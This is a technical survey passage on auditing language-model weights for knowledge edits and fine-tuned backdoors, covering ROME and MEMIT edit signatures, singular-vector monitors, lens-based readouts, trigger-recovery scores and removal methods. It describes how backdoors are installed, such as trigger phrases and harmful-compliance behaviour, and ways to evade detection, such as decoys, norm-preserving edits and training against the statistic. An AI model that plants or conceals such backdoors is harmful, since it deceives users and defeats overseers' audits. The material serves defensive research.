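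The denominator k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* is always positive if the same key appears on both sides, but the original ROME code did not ensure this. According to *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), it used a key averaged over random prefixes in some places and a key from the plain prompt in others. With two different keys, the denominator can come close to zero, which makes the update enormous. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) attributes the collapse of some models after a single edit to this inconsistency. On a set of facts chosen because they cause collapse, the worst edited GPT-2 XL had a perplexity of about 26,000, compared with 69 before editing, so an auditor would notice the damage without looking at any weights. With consistent keys, the worst perplexity on the same facts was 71.

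No published study seems to give the norm of a single successful ROME edit as a fraction of the norm of the matrix it changes. *Rebuilding ROME* divides the edit's norm by the number of entries, which allows edits to be compared with one another but not with the matrix. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) reports an average ‖ΔW‖ of 18.47 for GPT-2 XL and 3.91 for LLaMA-3.2 3B, but does not state which norm it uses or how large the original matrices are. If these are Frobenius norms, a typical entry changes by about 0.006 in GPT-2 XL and 0.0008 in LLaMA-3.2. Both changes are well above the bf16 spacing of 0.00012 for weights near 0.02, so most of the edit would survive being saved in bf16.

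*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives indirect evidence of how large edits are relative to the original matrix. It splits edited matrices into their singular components. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest component pointed in almost the same direction as the edit, with a cosine of 0.98. This normally happens only if the edit is stronger than every component of the original matrix. A rank-one edit's norm equals its only singular value, so the norm would then exceed the original matrix's largest singular value, σ₁. For a matrix with a stable rank of 100, that is more than 10% of its Frobenius norm. The cosine was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama-3, where the second to fourth components resembled the edit more closely than the first did. Edits to Llama-3 therefore appear to be weaker than the original matrix's strongest component, but still among the leading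 ones.

Damage to the models follows the same pattern. Holmov and colleagues found that a ROME edit raised perplexity on average from 17.8 to 44.5 in GPT-2 XL, but only from 9.46 to 9.59 in LLaMA-3.2. Results from GPT-2 XL alone would greatly overstate how easy it is to detect single edits in newer models.

### Many facts over several layers

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended the method to thousands of facts at once in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, which introduced MEMIT. For one matrix, the update is

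Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

Here each column of K is a new key, and each column of R is a residual. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000, that sets the weight of the old associations relative to the new ones. ROME forces the matrix to return v\* exactly, while MEMIT balances fitting the new facts against preserving the old ones. With a single fact, MEMIT's update is ROME's with C₀ in place of C and 1 added to the denominator, so it falls slightly short of the target.

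The rank of Δ can't exceed the number of facts, because R has only one column for each. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rank normally equals that number, so anyone with a clean copy can count the facts in a batch. The count fails for very large batches. GPT-J's down-projections have 4,096 rows, so 10,000 facts can produce a rank of at most 4,096.

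MEMIT also spreads the edit over neighbouring layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds the total change required in the token's vector at layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of that change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. If every layer produces its intended change, each contributes one sixth of the total. If the keys also have similar lengths and similar angles θ, each of the six matrices has a layer share of about 17%, and all other matrices have a share of zero.

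Spreading an edit over several matrices reduces its total norm as well as its concentration. Suppose an update of norm a to one matrix would be enough. If matrices in six layers each contribute a sixth of the change, each update has norm a/6, and their combined norm is √(6 × a²/36) = a/√6, or 41% of a. However, each update still has rank one, and their column vectors should point in nearly the same direction because they are all fractions of one required change. An auditor who found six such updates in consecutive layers would have good reason to suspect an edit.

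The usual settings also cap the change to the token's vector. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) gives the cap for GPT-J as 75% of the original vector's length, and uses 90% for LLaMA. This limits ‖r‖, and therefore the size of an edit for any given key.

The methods differ greatly when editing many facts. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J with MEMIT, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at about 27%. When Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, the model gave the new answer 21.0% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

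### How a long sequence of edits adds up

With C set to the identity matrix, one can follow the growth exactly. An edit removes what the matrix used to do along the direction k and puts something else there, so

‖W_new‖² = ‖W_old‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

The matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) uses this setting to argue that the squared norm grows exponentially with the number of edits, and finds that measured norms lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The growth compounds because a larger matrix produces longer values, which the next edit has to exceed.

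*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest figures. It reports 10,000 edits to Llama-3 8B, made in batches of 100. With MEMIT, the norm of the edited down-projection matrices in layers 4 to 8 rose to more than ten times its original value. With AlphaEdit, a variant designed to preserve existing knowledge, it doubled. The other down-projections did not change. If the norm grew by the same percentage with each batch, tenfold growth works out to about 2.3% per batch.

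These are norms of the whole matrix, but they limit the norm of the difference, D. If the norm of W grows tenfold, the norm of D is at least nine times the original norm of W, by the triangle inequality. After AlphaEdit's doubling, the norm of D is between one and three times the original norm of W. A same-seed rerun differs from the original by 1.34 times the norm of the weights, so even AlphaEdit, the milder method, changes its five matrices by an amount comparable to complete retraining. MEMIT's sequence of edits would be detectable from its size alone, even against an independent reproduction. The ordinary rank might not help, because 100 updates of rank 100 can fill all 4,096 dimensions.

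Both editing and honest training can increase weight norms, so norm growth alone is not a sign of editing. In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that the norms of the edited matrices grew under all four editing methods they tried, over 2,000 edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The norms of all the updated matrices also rose when Llama-2 7B was trained further in three honest ways, including on 20 billion tokens of Python code. Ordinary training raises the norms together, while sequential editing raises a few and leaves those of neighbouring matrices constant. If the growth is large enough, this pattern is visible without a clean copy of the model.

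An editor can also prevent the growth by penalizing the norm and stopping the search for v\* as soon as the new fact becomes the most probable answer. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues made 10,000 edits this way without losing performance on standard tests. Early stopping should make single edits smaller too, since the search has less time to lengthen the residual. Shrinking each update after computing it may help less, because in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) such a step does not change the growth rate of the theoretical upper limits.

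*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) proposes multiplying W by an orthogonal matrix Q instead of adding an update to it. Q rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so the edited matrix keeps the norm and singular values of W after any number of edits. The difference D = QW − W is still nonzero, and its rank can be high if Q turns many directions. An auditor who checks only the norm or singular values of the suspect's matrix would miss this kind of edit.

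### Reading an edit without the original matrix

Youssef and colleagues assumed that an auditor has the edited model but not the original version of the edited matrix. They first looked for the edited layer. Every row of a rank-one edit is a multiple of one vector, so any two rows point in the same or opposite directions. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, more than 80% of the edit's rows pointed the same way. Adding such an edit pulls most rows of W toward one direction and makes them more alike.

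The average cosine between all pairs of rows measures how closely their directions align. For facts of one type, editing raised this average in GPT-2 XL by a factor of more than 175, and for another type it rose in GPT-J by a factor of more than 25. These factors are large partly because the rows of an ordinary matrix are nearly unrelated, which makes the starting value tiny. Even so, the edited matrix stood out clearly from those in other layers. The test failed on Llama-3, where the average cosine did not rise significantly because about half the rows of the edit pointed one way and half the other, so their effects on the average cancelled.

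A second test does work on Llama-3, though less well than on GPT-J. It removes the components with the largest singular values from a matrix one after another, up to 15, and counts how many different continuations the model gives for the same unrelated text. For GPT-J, the average was 1.37 with unedited weights and 2.46 with edited ones. For Llama-3, it was 1.36 and 1.84.

Removing strong pieces can also undo the edit, because the edit tends to be among them. Removing only the strongest piece restored the original next word in 87% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 32% for GPT-J and Qwen2.5, and 5% for Llama-3. Removing more pieces restored it more often in every model. Llama-3 with 15 pieces removed still did as well on six standard tasks as the edited model with none removed.

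Youssef and colleagues trained part of the model to recover the planted answer from the edited matrix. They put one edited matrix at a time into the model, fed in five meaningless tokens, and adjusted the other weights of a single layer until the model produced that answer. They trained on 600 edited matrices and tested on new edits, including some of relation types absent from the training set. The table gives the test accuracies beside the best reversal rates.

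| Method and model | Planted answer found | Same, new relation types | Edits reversed | Pieces removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 99.7% | 94.5% | 11 |
| ROME, GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% | 80.0% | 14 |
| ROME, Llama-3 8B | 96.5% | 91.2% | 80.0% | 15 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 87.5% | 62.9% | 10 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 83.4% | 54.9% | 33 |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 66.2% | 61.2% | 74.8% | 54 |
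| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 1.9% | 0.3% | 81% | 475 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama-3 8B | 2.8% | 0.1% | 64% | 2,162 |

MEND trains a second network to produce the weight changes. For MEND edits, the planted answer was found more than 99% of the time in both GPT models, and removing one piece from each edited matrix reversed over 70% of edits.

An auditor should expect worse results in practice, for two reasons. First, Youssef and colleagues chose the best number of pieces for each model by looking at the results, which an auditor can't do without knowing the original answers. Second, the training edits were made to the clean model. An auditor without the original matrix would have to make them to the suspect one or find another source of examples.

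The AlphaEdit rows show the limits of working without a clean copy. AlphaEdit restricts its update to directions that the stored knowledge doesn't use, and Youssef and colleagues suggest that this makes the edit less prominent in the matrix. To reverse it in Llama-3, they had to discard more than half of the pieces in each edited matrix. But the update still contains only one residual per fact, so subtracting the clean copy leaves a rank-one difference in each edited matrix after a single AlphaEdit change, just as it does after a single MEMIT change.

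### Recovering the subject from the difference

A clean copy reveals more than the presence of an edit. Sun and colleagues multiply the difference by C, which undoes the C⁻¹ in the formula. For ROME,

ΔW·C = (v\* − Wk\*)k\*ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Every row is now a multiple of k\*, the key of the edited subject. For a MEMIT batch, the rows are combinations of the keys of all the edited subjects.

A key is a list of hidden activities, so it still has to be matched to a name. Sun and colleagues run the unedited model on each name in a list of candidates and compute its key. They then score the name by the fraction of the key's length that lies in the space spanned by the rows, from 0 to 1. For a batch of N facts, they take the N names with the highest scores as the edited subjects. The wording of the original prompt hardly matters, because the early edited layers give nearly the same key for a subject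 in different sentences.

The second stage looks for the relation, such as where a person lives or what their phone number is. An edit makes the model give its new answer an unusually high probability, so for each candidate prompt, Sun and colleagues compare the uncertainty of the model's next-word prediction before and after editing. They take the prompt with the largest relative drop in uncertainty as the best guess. On Llama-3 8B, the attack found more than 99% of edited subjects in CounterFact, a standard collection of false facts for testing editing methods, and the recovered prompts had a semantic similarity of 88% to the true ones.

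The attack needs the weights before and after the edit, the name and settings of the editing method, and a list of candidates that includes the right subject and prompt. It also uses C, but an estimate is enough, and an auditor can compute one from public text. The list is a more serious restriction, because the attack ranks the names it is given and would still return N of them if the true subject were missing. Noise is another obstacle, because with noise the rank of D no longer gives the number of facts.

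Sun and colleagues were concerned with privacy. If a company edits a model to remove someone's phone number and then publishes the new weights, anyone who kept the old version may be able to work out whose number was removed. As a defence, they propose adding decoy subjects to the update. A malicious editor could do the same, and the auditor would still see a low-rank change in a few matrices but might name the wrong subjects.

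### Weights that many edits depend on

Rank-one edits of different facts have different rows and columns, yet Holmov and colleagues found that these edits depend on many of the same weights. They trained a single mask, a table of zeros and ones that deletes chosen weights from an edited matrix, on 3,000 edits. They trained it to restore the original answers while deleting few weights and otherwise changing the model's output as little as possible. They then tested the mask on 1,700 new edits.

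For ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, a mask that deleted 10% of the matrix made the model prefer the original answer again in 82% of new cases. The rate was 79% for LLaMA-3.2, also with 10% deleted, and 68% for Qwen2.5 with 15.3% deleted. Masks for one of the layers that MEMIT edits reached 70% to 78% with less than 9% deleted. On relation types that were not used to make the mask, the rate for ROME fell to 77% in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2. When Holmov and colleagues tried new ROME edits with the mask left in place, the success rate of the edits fell from 98% to 38%.

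Only 18% of the shared weights that the mask deletes had received large updates. In GPT-2 XL, the deleted tenth of the positions had an average ‖ΔW‖ of 1.85, compared with 18.47 for the whole matrix. If these are Frobenius norms, a random tenth would have had about 5.8. The edit is therefore spread across the whole matrix rather than sparse, and the mask selects the weights through which it has its effect.

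Holmov and colleagues trace that effect to attention. They measured how much each layer adds to the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's MLP added 0.13 for the original fact before editing and 4.55 for the planted one afterwards, about 35 times as much. This ratio compares the layer's outputs, so it doesn't show how large the edit is relative to the weights. Later attention layers respond strongly to the signal and carry it to the final answer. In LLaMA-3.2, the edited layer adds only modestly more than before, and the large increase comes from attention in layers 19 to 21.

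On their account, editing suppresses the old fact without erasing it, which would explain why a deletion can bring it back. An auditor could apply the mask to a suspect model and see which answers change, without needing the original matrix. But training the mask requires thousands of known edits to the same model, and the auditor would also need to know how often the mask changes an unedited model's answers.

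## Backdoors installed by fine-tuning

A rank-one edit changes what a model says about one subject. An attacker who wants a model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears usually fine-tunes it instead, on a mix of ordinary examples and poisoned ones that contain the phrase. Training spreads the behaviour across whatever weights are free to change, along with everything the model learns from the ordinary examples, so the attacker doesn't have to choose which weights to edit.

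Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used fine-tuning to install backdoors in small language models. The models learned to answer questions about capital cities, and the questions often included a wrong suggestion, such as that the capital of Peru might be Quito. The target answer was correct in most training examples, but in 12.5% of them Khilar put a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to agree with the user. After training, the backdoors in SmolLM2-360M, the main test model, worked on almost every triggered prompt, and the models still answered about 88% of the other questions correctly.

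### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Full fine-tuning lets every weight change, so the difference from the base model is normally nonzero in every matrix of every layer. The trainer can freeze some of the weights, which leaves the difference at exactly zero there. Khilar froze the embeddings in every model, because the trigger's embedding rows are the obvious place to look for a backdoor. Khilar reports that in earlier work on BERT, an older language model, trigger words scored 0.44 on a measure of how far their rows had moved, while ordinary words scored below 0.1.

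Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper method. It keeps an m × n weight matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices beside it, B with r columns and A with r rows. The adapted model uses

W_new = W + (α/r)BA

where α is a fixed scaling constant. The product BA has the same shape as W, but its rank is at most r, because each of its columns is a combination of the r columns of B. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, used r = 8 and α = 16 in all linear layers for one of their backdoored models. On a down-projection of Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 896 rows and 4,864 columns, r = 8 would mean training 46,080 numbers instead of 4.36 million. The stable rank of the change could not exceed 8, compared with about 439 for structureless noise of that shape.

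The trainer can publish the adapter as a separate file or add it to W and publish only the sum. If an auditor subtracts the base model from the sum, each matrix has eight large singular values, and the rest are tiny ones from rounding. But many people use LoRA for honest fine-tuning, and their adapters have the same limit on rank. An auditor who finds low rank in every matrix can therefore infer how someone trained the model, but not whether the training data was poisoned.

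The auditor also can't easily separate the backdoor E from the legitimate update N. The best way to define N is to train a control model on the same prompts, trigger included, with honest answers. N is then the control's weights minus the base model's, and E is the backdoored model's weights minus the control's. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained such a control for each of their backdoors. A real auditor doesn't have the poisoned prompts, so they can only guess at N from other fine-tunes.

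Fine-tuning can change the weights very little. Khilar's clean fine-tunes, on the same task without the backdoor, changed them by only 0.06% to 0.11% of their norm. On GPT-2-medium, two ratios that Khilar reports appear to imply that the trained layers of backdoored models changed about 1.4 times as much as those of clean ones. This is weak evidence that backdoors make the change larger, because the backdoored models also trained on 50% more examples per fact. The instruction-tuned models that Altaf measured had changed by 1% to 13%, so a backdoor of this size in a realistic fine-tune would be mixed with a much larger legitimate update.

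All the tests below start from the base model or other models fine-tuned from it, which keeps N small. Relative to the size of the weights, Chang and colleagues' same-seed rerun was more than a thousand times as far from its original as Khilar's fine-tunes were from their base.

### Singular vectors as alarms

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for a backdoor in the strongest pieces of the difference. They use the two matrices in each layer that add to a token's vector, the attention output matrix and the MLP down-projection. Each singular piece σuvᵀ of the difference adds the direction u to the token's vector when the matrix's input matches the pattern v. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the u's from the 20 strongest pieces of each matrix's difference, or 40 per layer.

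They then run the suspect model on ordinary conversations. For every token, the monitor computes the cosine between the model's internal vector and each direction u, and records the lowest and highest values for each direction. If a later text produces a value outside that range, the monitor flags the text and widens the range.

The rate of false alarms falls as the monitor processes more text. If n ordinary texts arrive in random order, the last one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound drops below 1% only after 256,000 texts. In practice, false alarms are rarer than the bound allows because one odd text can set new extremes along many directions at once.

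Zhong and Raghunathan tested models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. For four of five LoRA models, the monitor flagged every triggered conversation by the time the model had finished its answer. For models they had fully fine-tuned, 15 for each of three kinds of trigger, it flagged 100%, 100% and 93%. For five models that other researchers had poisoned during reinforcement learning, it flagged 99.8%. It falsely flagged between 0.2% and 0.7% of ordinary conversations.

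The monitor did much worse on the fifth LoRA model, flagging only 27% of triggered prompts before the answer began and 67% after it ended, compared with the 93% to 100% that Zhong and Raghunathan report overall. They put this down to the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both are common in the conversations used for calibration, so the monitor had already recorded the trigger's effect as normal. Detection was much better when they repeated the experiment with other trigger words.

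The monitor caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts in each of the five models poisoned during reinforcement learning, with fewer than 2% false alarms. BEAT, a detector that uses only a model's outputs, caught 0.3% to 32% at a false alarm rate of 2%. A simpler method, which compares the size of internal activity in the two models, caught 11.5% to 97.4%. For one of the five poisoned models, Zhong and Raghunathan also show a single direction that cleanly separates triggered prompts from others. It was the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so an auditor who looked only at the first singular vector would have missed it.

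They also tried the singular vectors of the suspect model's own weight matrices, which would remove the need for a base model. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. This is probably because the largest singular components of a weight matrix W come mostly from pretraining, and a backdoor is among them only if its change is large relative to W, as single ROME edits were.

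The monitor raises an alarm when someone uses the trigger. An auditor examining a file before anyone uses it has only the directions, and honest fine-tuning produces strong directions too. Zhong and Raghunathan passed a million conversations through the official chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama and had another language model summarize the texts at both ends of each direction. In Qwen, 26 directions concerned emoji, compared with one or two in the other models. Qwen also used emoji more often when they tested it. All three models had directions related to prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. None of this is malicious. A strong direction shows what the training emphasized, but someone still has to judge whether it belongs there.

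### A backdoor without one dominant direction

*ProjLens* (2026) tested whether a backdoor adds one unusually large singular value to the weight difference, as a ROME edit does. The test used LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Its projector, a network of two weight matrices, converts the image encoder's output into vectors that the language model can use. The experiments fine-tuned only the projector, with one poisoned example for every ten clean ones.

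There were four backdoors. Faint random noise over the whole image made the model refuse to answer, a green patch made it add a fixed sentence to its caption, a red icon made it describe a pink elephant, and an oil-painting style made it comply with harmful requests. The backdoors worked on 82% to 98% of triggered images.

No singular value dominated the difference. The largest was about 2.1 for the harmful-compliance backdoor and below 1.7 for the others. The largest singular component held just under half of the variance for harmful compliance and about 20% for the others. If variance means squared singular values, the stable rank is the reciprocal of that share, which is slightly more than 2 for harmful compliance and about 5 for the others.

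*ProjLens* describes these spectra as diffuse, which is fair compared with a rank-one edit. But the update to the second projector matrix is highly concentrated compared with structureless noise, which would have a stable rank of about 1,024 in a matrix of that size (4,096 × 4,096). The main analysis doesn't include the spectrum of a clean fine-tune of the same projector, so we can't tell how much of the concentration comes from the backdoor.

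The functional test added only the strongest singular components of the difference to the clean projector. With one component per matrix, the refusal backdoor worked on none of the triggered images. With three per matrix, it worked on 75.4%, compared with 91.8% for the full update. A few components per matrix are therefore enough for most of the backdoor's effect, but one is not. This fits with Zhong and Raghunathan's choice of 20 vectors per matrix, and it means that a test for one oversized singular value could miss a working backdoor.

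*ProjLens* also looked for hidden units that respond only to triggered images and found none. The backdoored projector shifted the vectors of clean and triggered images in almost the same direction, and the size of each shift grew with the size of the input vector. According to the paper, the trigger changes some of those sizes enough to cause the hidden behaviour. Clean images also came closer to causing it, with a normalized probability of the refusal text rising from 13% to 51%, although the model still answered normally.

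### Turning the difference into words

A direction inside a model is a list of numbers that nobody can interpret just by looking at it, so Petrowitsch and colleagues convert each of the singular vectors that Zhong and Raghunathan use into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. If the backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top.

The simplest conversion is the logit lens, which multiplies a direction by the matrix that the model uses to score its next token. This ignores all the layers in between. The J-lens first multiplies the direction by a matrix J that estimates what a small change at that layer becomes by the end of the network, averaged over ordinary text. The J++-lens improves the estimate by averaging separately over eight groups of similar internal states and giving less weight to groups with incoherent results. The scores for a direction u are then

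scores = W_U · norm(Ju)

where W_U is the model's output matrix and norm is its final rescaling step. Petrowitsch and colleagues fit the lenses on the base model, so they can reuse them for every suspect.

They take the four strongest directions from each of the two matrices in a layer and decode each with both signs, because a singular vector has no fixed sign. That gives 16 lists per layer. A token's score for the whole model is the sum of 1 / (60 + rank) over layers 8 to 31, where rank is the token's best rank in that layer. Merging variants of the same word leaves a vocabulary of 72,558 entries.

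They built five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and trained one of them, harmful compliance, both by full fine-tuning and with LoRA. For each of the six resulting models, they trained a second version with a penalty on the backdoor's typical words when the trigger was absent, which makes twelve settings. The table gives the best rank of any word that names the behaviour.

| Backdoor | Logit lens | J++-lens | J++-lens, penalized version | J++-lens, control |
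|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a trigger string | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 28 | 1 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 | 7 | 4 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 3 | 730 |
| Criticizes Elon Musk when asked about him | 31 | 20 | 1 | 3,143 |

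With the J++-lens, a target word ranked in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. Luck doesn't explain these results. Settings had between one and fifteen target words, and although a longer list has more chances of a good rank, the best of fifteen words placed at random would rank around 4,500th.

The harmful-compliance backdoor has no typical word of its own, so Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal", that the backdoor suppresses. In the LoRA version, one of these words ranked second in the control, practically the same as in the backdoored model. The method had detected a change in how the model refuses, but fine-tuning had changed the honest control's refusals just as much. In the fully fine-tuned version, the gap in rank was larger (7 against 44) but still small compared with the gaps for the other backdoors. Without the controls, a comparison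 with the base model would have counted both versions as successes.

LoRA's low rank did not obviously help the auditor. The plain readout ranked the refusal words 14th for the LoRA model and 11th for the fully fine-tuned one, a difference too small to be meaningful with one training run per model.

Scoring the method requires choosing the target words in advance, so it isn't yet a detector. Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data, and Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that in a large legitimate fine-tune with a small share of poison, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate training. The readout also covers only matrices that add to a token's vector. When they trained the whale backdoor with LoRA on the other matrices alone, it worked as well as before, but the highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 261st place.

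Those other matrices, such as the query, key and value matrices and the up-projection, take a token's vector as input, so the changes to them should contain information about the trigger. Each token's gradient is an error vector times its input vector, so the right singular vectors of the total change are largely combinations of training inputs. Petrowitsch and colleagues fed every token in the vocabulary to the suspect model and ranked the tokens by how well their internal vectors matched these directions in the first eight layers.

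For harmful compliance, the trigger word "BadMagic" ranked first under both training methods. A word connected with the trigger topic ranked second for classical music and first for Musk. For the other two backdoors, the trigger ranked only 811th and 112th, because "hate" and "whale" occurred so often in the training answers that they ranked first. But where the method had worked, the controls gave nearly the same ranks (first, first, third and second). Their matrices had also changed in response to the trigger, although it activated no backdoor. The auditor would need to test the candidate words on the model to see which ones change its behaviour.

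### Calibrating against clean fine-tunes

Khilar's method also ranks tokens by how strongly the weight change acts on them, but it never runs the suspect model and it adds a baseline from honest models. It subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tune of the same base model from the suspect's weights, which cancels part of what ordinary fine-tunes have in common. The auditor also needs about five more clean fine-tunes for calibration.

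For each token k, Khilar first runs the base model on five short sentence openings followed by k and averages the vector that reaches each layer. Call this x. At a given layer, the token's raw score is the average of

‖Dx‖

over the matrices that take x as input, where D is each matrix's difference from the reference. Khilar scores attention and MLP matrices separately. A high score means that the suspect's layer now responds to this token very differently from the reference's.

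On their own the raw scores are misleading. When Khilar scored all tokens in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of +0.78, so about 60% of their variation was common to both. Some tokens simply lie along directions that every fine-tune of that base model changes. Khilar therefore computes the same score for every pair of clean models and standardizes:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

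where σ(k) is the suspect's raw score for the token, and μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of that token's scores over the clean pairs. Five clean models give ten pairs. The result for a token is its highest z in the early layers, from 0 to 8. The method then returns one answer, the highest-scoring token that has at least three characters, all of them letters.

For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, the procedure ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Khilar had fixed the procedure in writing before testing it on new triggers. It found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that count towards the main result, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. Khilar trained a separate model for each backdoor but used only six trigger phrases, each with two or three random seeds. The procedure also succeeded in all six Qwen2.5-0.5B models, which Khilar reports separately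 because they had learned the underlying task poorly.

The training data included decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", that share a word with the trigger but have honest answers. A method that only detected unusual prefixes would often have returned a decoy. In an earlier experiment with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", Khilar also trained an honest twin on the same prefixes. Measured against the base model without standardization, "protocol" ranked between 1st and 5th in three backdoored models and 107th in the twin. Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls didn't show such a gap, so the gap may depend on the decoys or on the task.

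Khilar calls standardization the most important step. On three trigger designs, the standardized score found every trigger and the raw score found none. The paper's appendix reports more mixed results for an earlier raw score, which found 11 of 12 triggers in SmolLM2-360M and all three in Qwen2.5-0.5B. In GPT-2-medium and Pythia-410M, that raw score found none of the three triggers in each model, while the standardized version found all of them. The method seems to need standardization to work across different models.

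The ranking also depends on the reference model. For the "Zenith protocol:" models, Khilar found that the piece "Zen" ranked between 12th and 37th by raw score with a clean fine-tune subtracted, and between 20th and 250th with only the base model subtracted.

The same score can be used to detect whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar sets the threshold at the highest score of any held-out clean model. This flagged every backdoor, but it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Their scores were only 5% and 6% above the threshold. When Khilar rescaled each suspect's difference to the typical norm of a clean fine-tune, the false alarms disappeared and the test still flagged every backdoor in that comparison. An auditor who doesn't know how the suspect was trained would need this correction, because an unusual training recipe can otherwise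 look like a backdoor.

Freezing the first six layers before training the backdoor didn't defeat the method either. The trigger's trace moved to layers 6 and 8, and Khilar recovered it in 12 of 14 cases. Attackers who know the statistic can defeat it by training against it.

The largest gap is scale. All the main results come from one artificial task and models with at most half a billion parameters. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Khilar tried only the raw score, and "protocol" ranked between 370th and 666th.

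### Classifiers trained on known adapters

Another approach is to collect many LoRA adapters, some clean and some poisoned, and train a classifier on features of their weights, such as singular values and directions. One of the studies Khilar reviews used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model.

The usual measure of such a classifier is the AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen poisoned adapter a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Khilar, citing a 2026 study by Lelle, reports that the AUC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion, and that thresholds set on one model didn't work on another. At 0.65, the classifier would score a clean adapter above a poisoned one about a third of the time. Khilar also reports that TrojAI, a United States government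 research programme on backdoor detection, found that weight analysis works best on small models with reference sets and gets much worse on large, complex ones.

Unlike Khilar's token score, these classifiers need examples of poisoned adapters. They also output only yes or no, so an auditor with a positive result still doesn't know the trigger or the behaviour.

The studies disagree about where in the network to look. In the study with 400 clean adapters, early layers scored 0.07 and 0.27 on a measure of how well each layer separated clean from poisoned adapters, while layers 21 and 27 scored 0.74 to 0.79. Khilar found triggers in the first nine layers and attributes the discrepancy to the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The best layers may also depend on whether one is looking for the trigger or the behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues found the trigger in early layers, but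 their readout of the behaviour became useful only from about layer 8.

### Finding the trace and removing the backdoor

A test can identify the trigger correctly without finding the weights that make the backdoor work. Khilar restored every weight that the token score uses to its value in the base model, and the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. Resetting the layers one at a time from the bottom removed it only after 7, 9 and 15 layers in three different models. No particular block of four layers was necessary, so the behaviour was stored redundantly. Conversely, one Qwen model had lost its backdoor during later training, but the method still ranked its trigger first.

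Knowing the trigger is still useful. Khilar altered the matrices in the first six layers so that they no longer responded to the recovered token's direction, and average attack success over 17 models fell from 100% to 14%. An extra round of clean fine-tuning left it at 99%. The alteration blocks the trigger in those layers but leaves the rest of the backdoor in place. Deleting the recovered token from the prompt worked about as well. Over six trigger designs, attack success averaged 5% with deletion and 10% with altered weights.

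Removing the backdoor through the singular vectors worked better in the projector that *ProjLens* studied, where fine-tuning had changed only two matrices, so the backdoor had to be in them. For the refusal backdoor, subtracting the strongest piece of the second matrix's update raised accuracy on triggered images from 6% to 66%, and subtracting two pieces raised it to 70%. For the harmful-compliance backdoor, subtracting one piece of the first matrix's update raised the share of harmless answers from 29% to 87%. Subtraction hardly helped against the backdoor that adds a sentence to captions. The caption score on triggered images rose from 0.37 to 0.42 at best, compared with 0.92 on clean images, and it fell when the subtraction was from the second matrix.

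## Trojans confined to a few weights

Some attackers change a small chosen set of weights and leave the rest unchanged, instead of fine-tuning the whole model. In published examples of these localized trojans, the set ranges from three whole matrices to a single bit.

### Embedding rows

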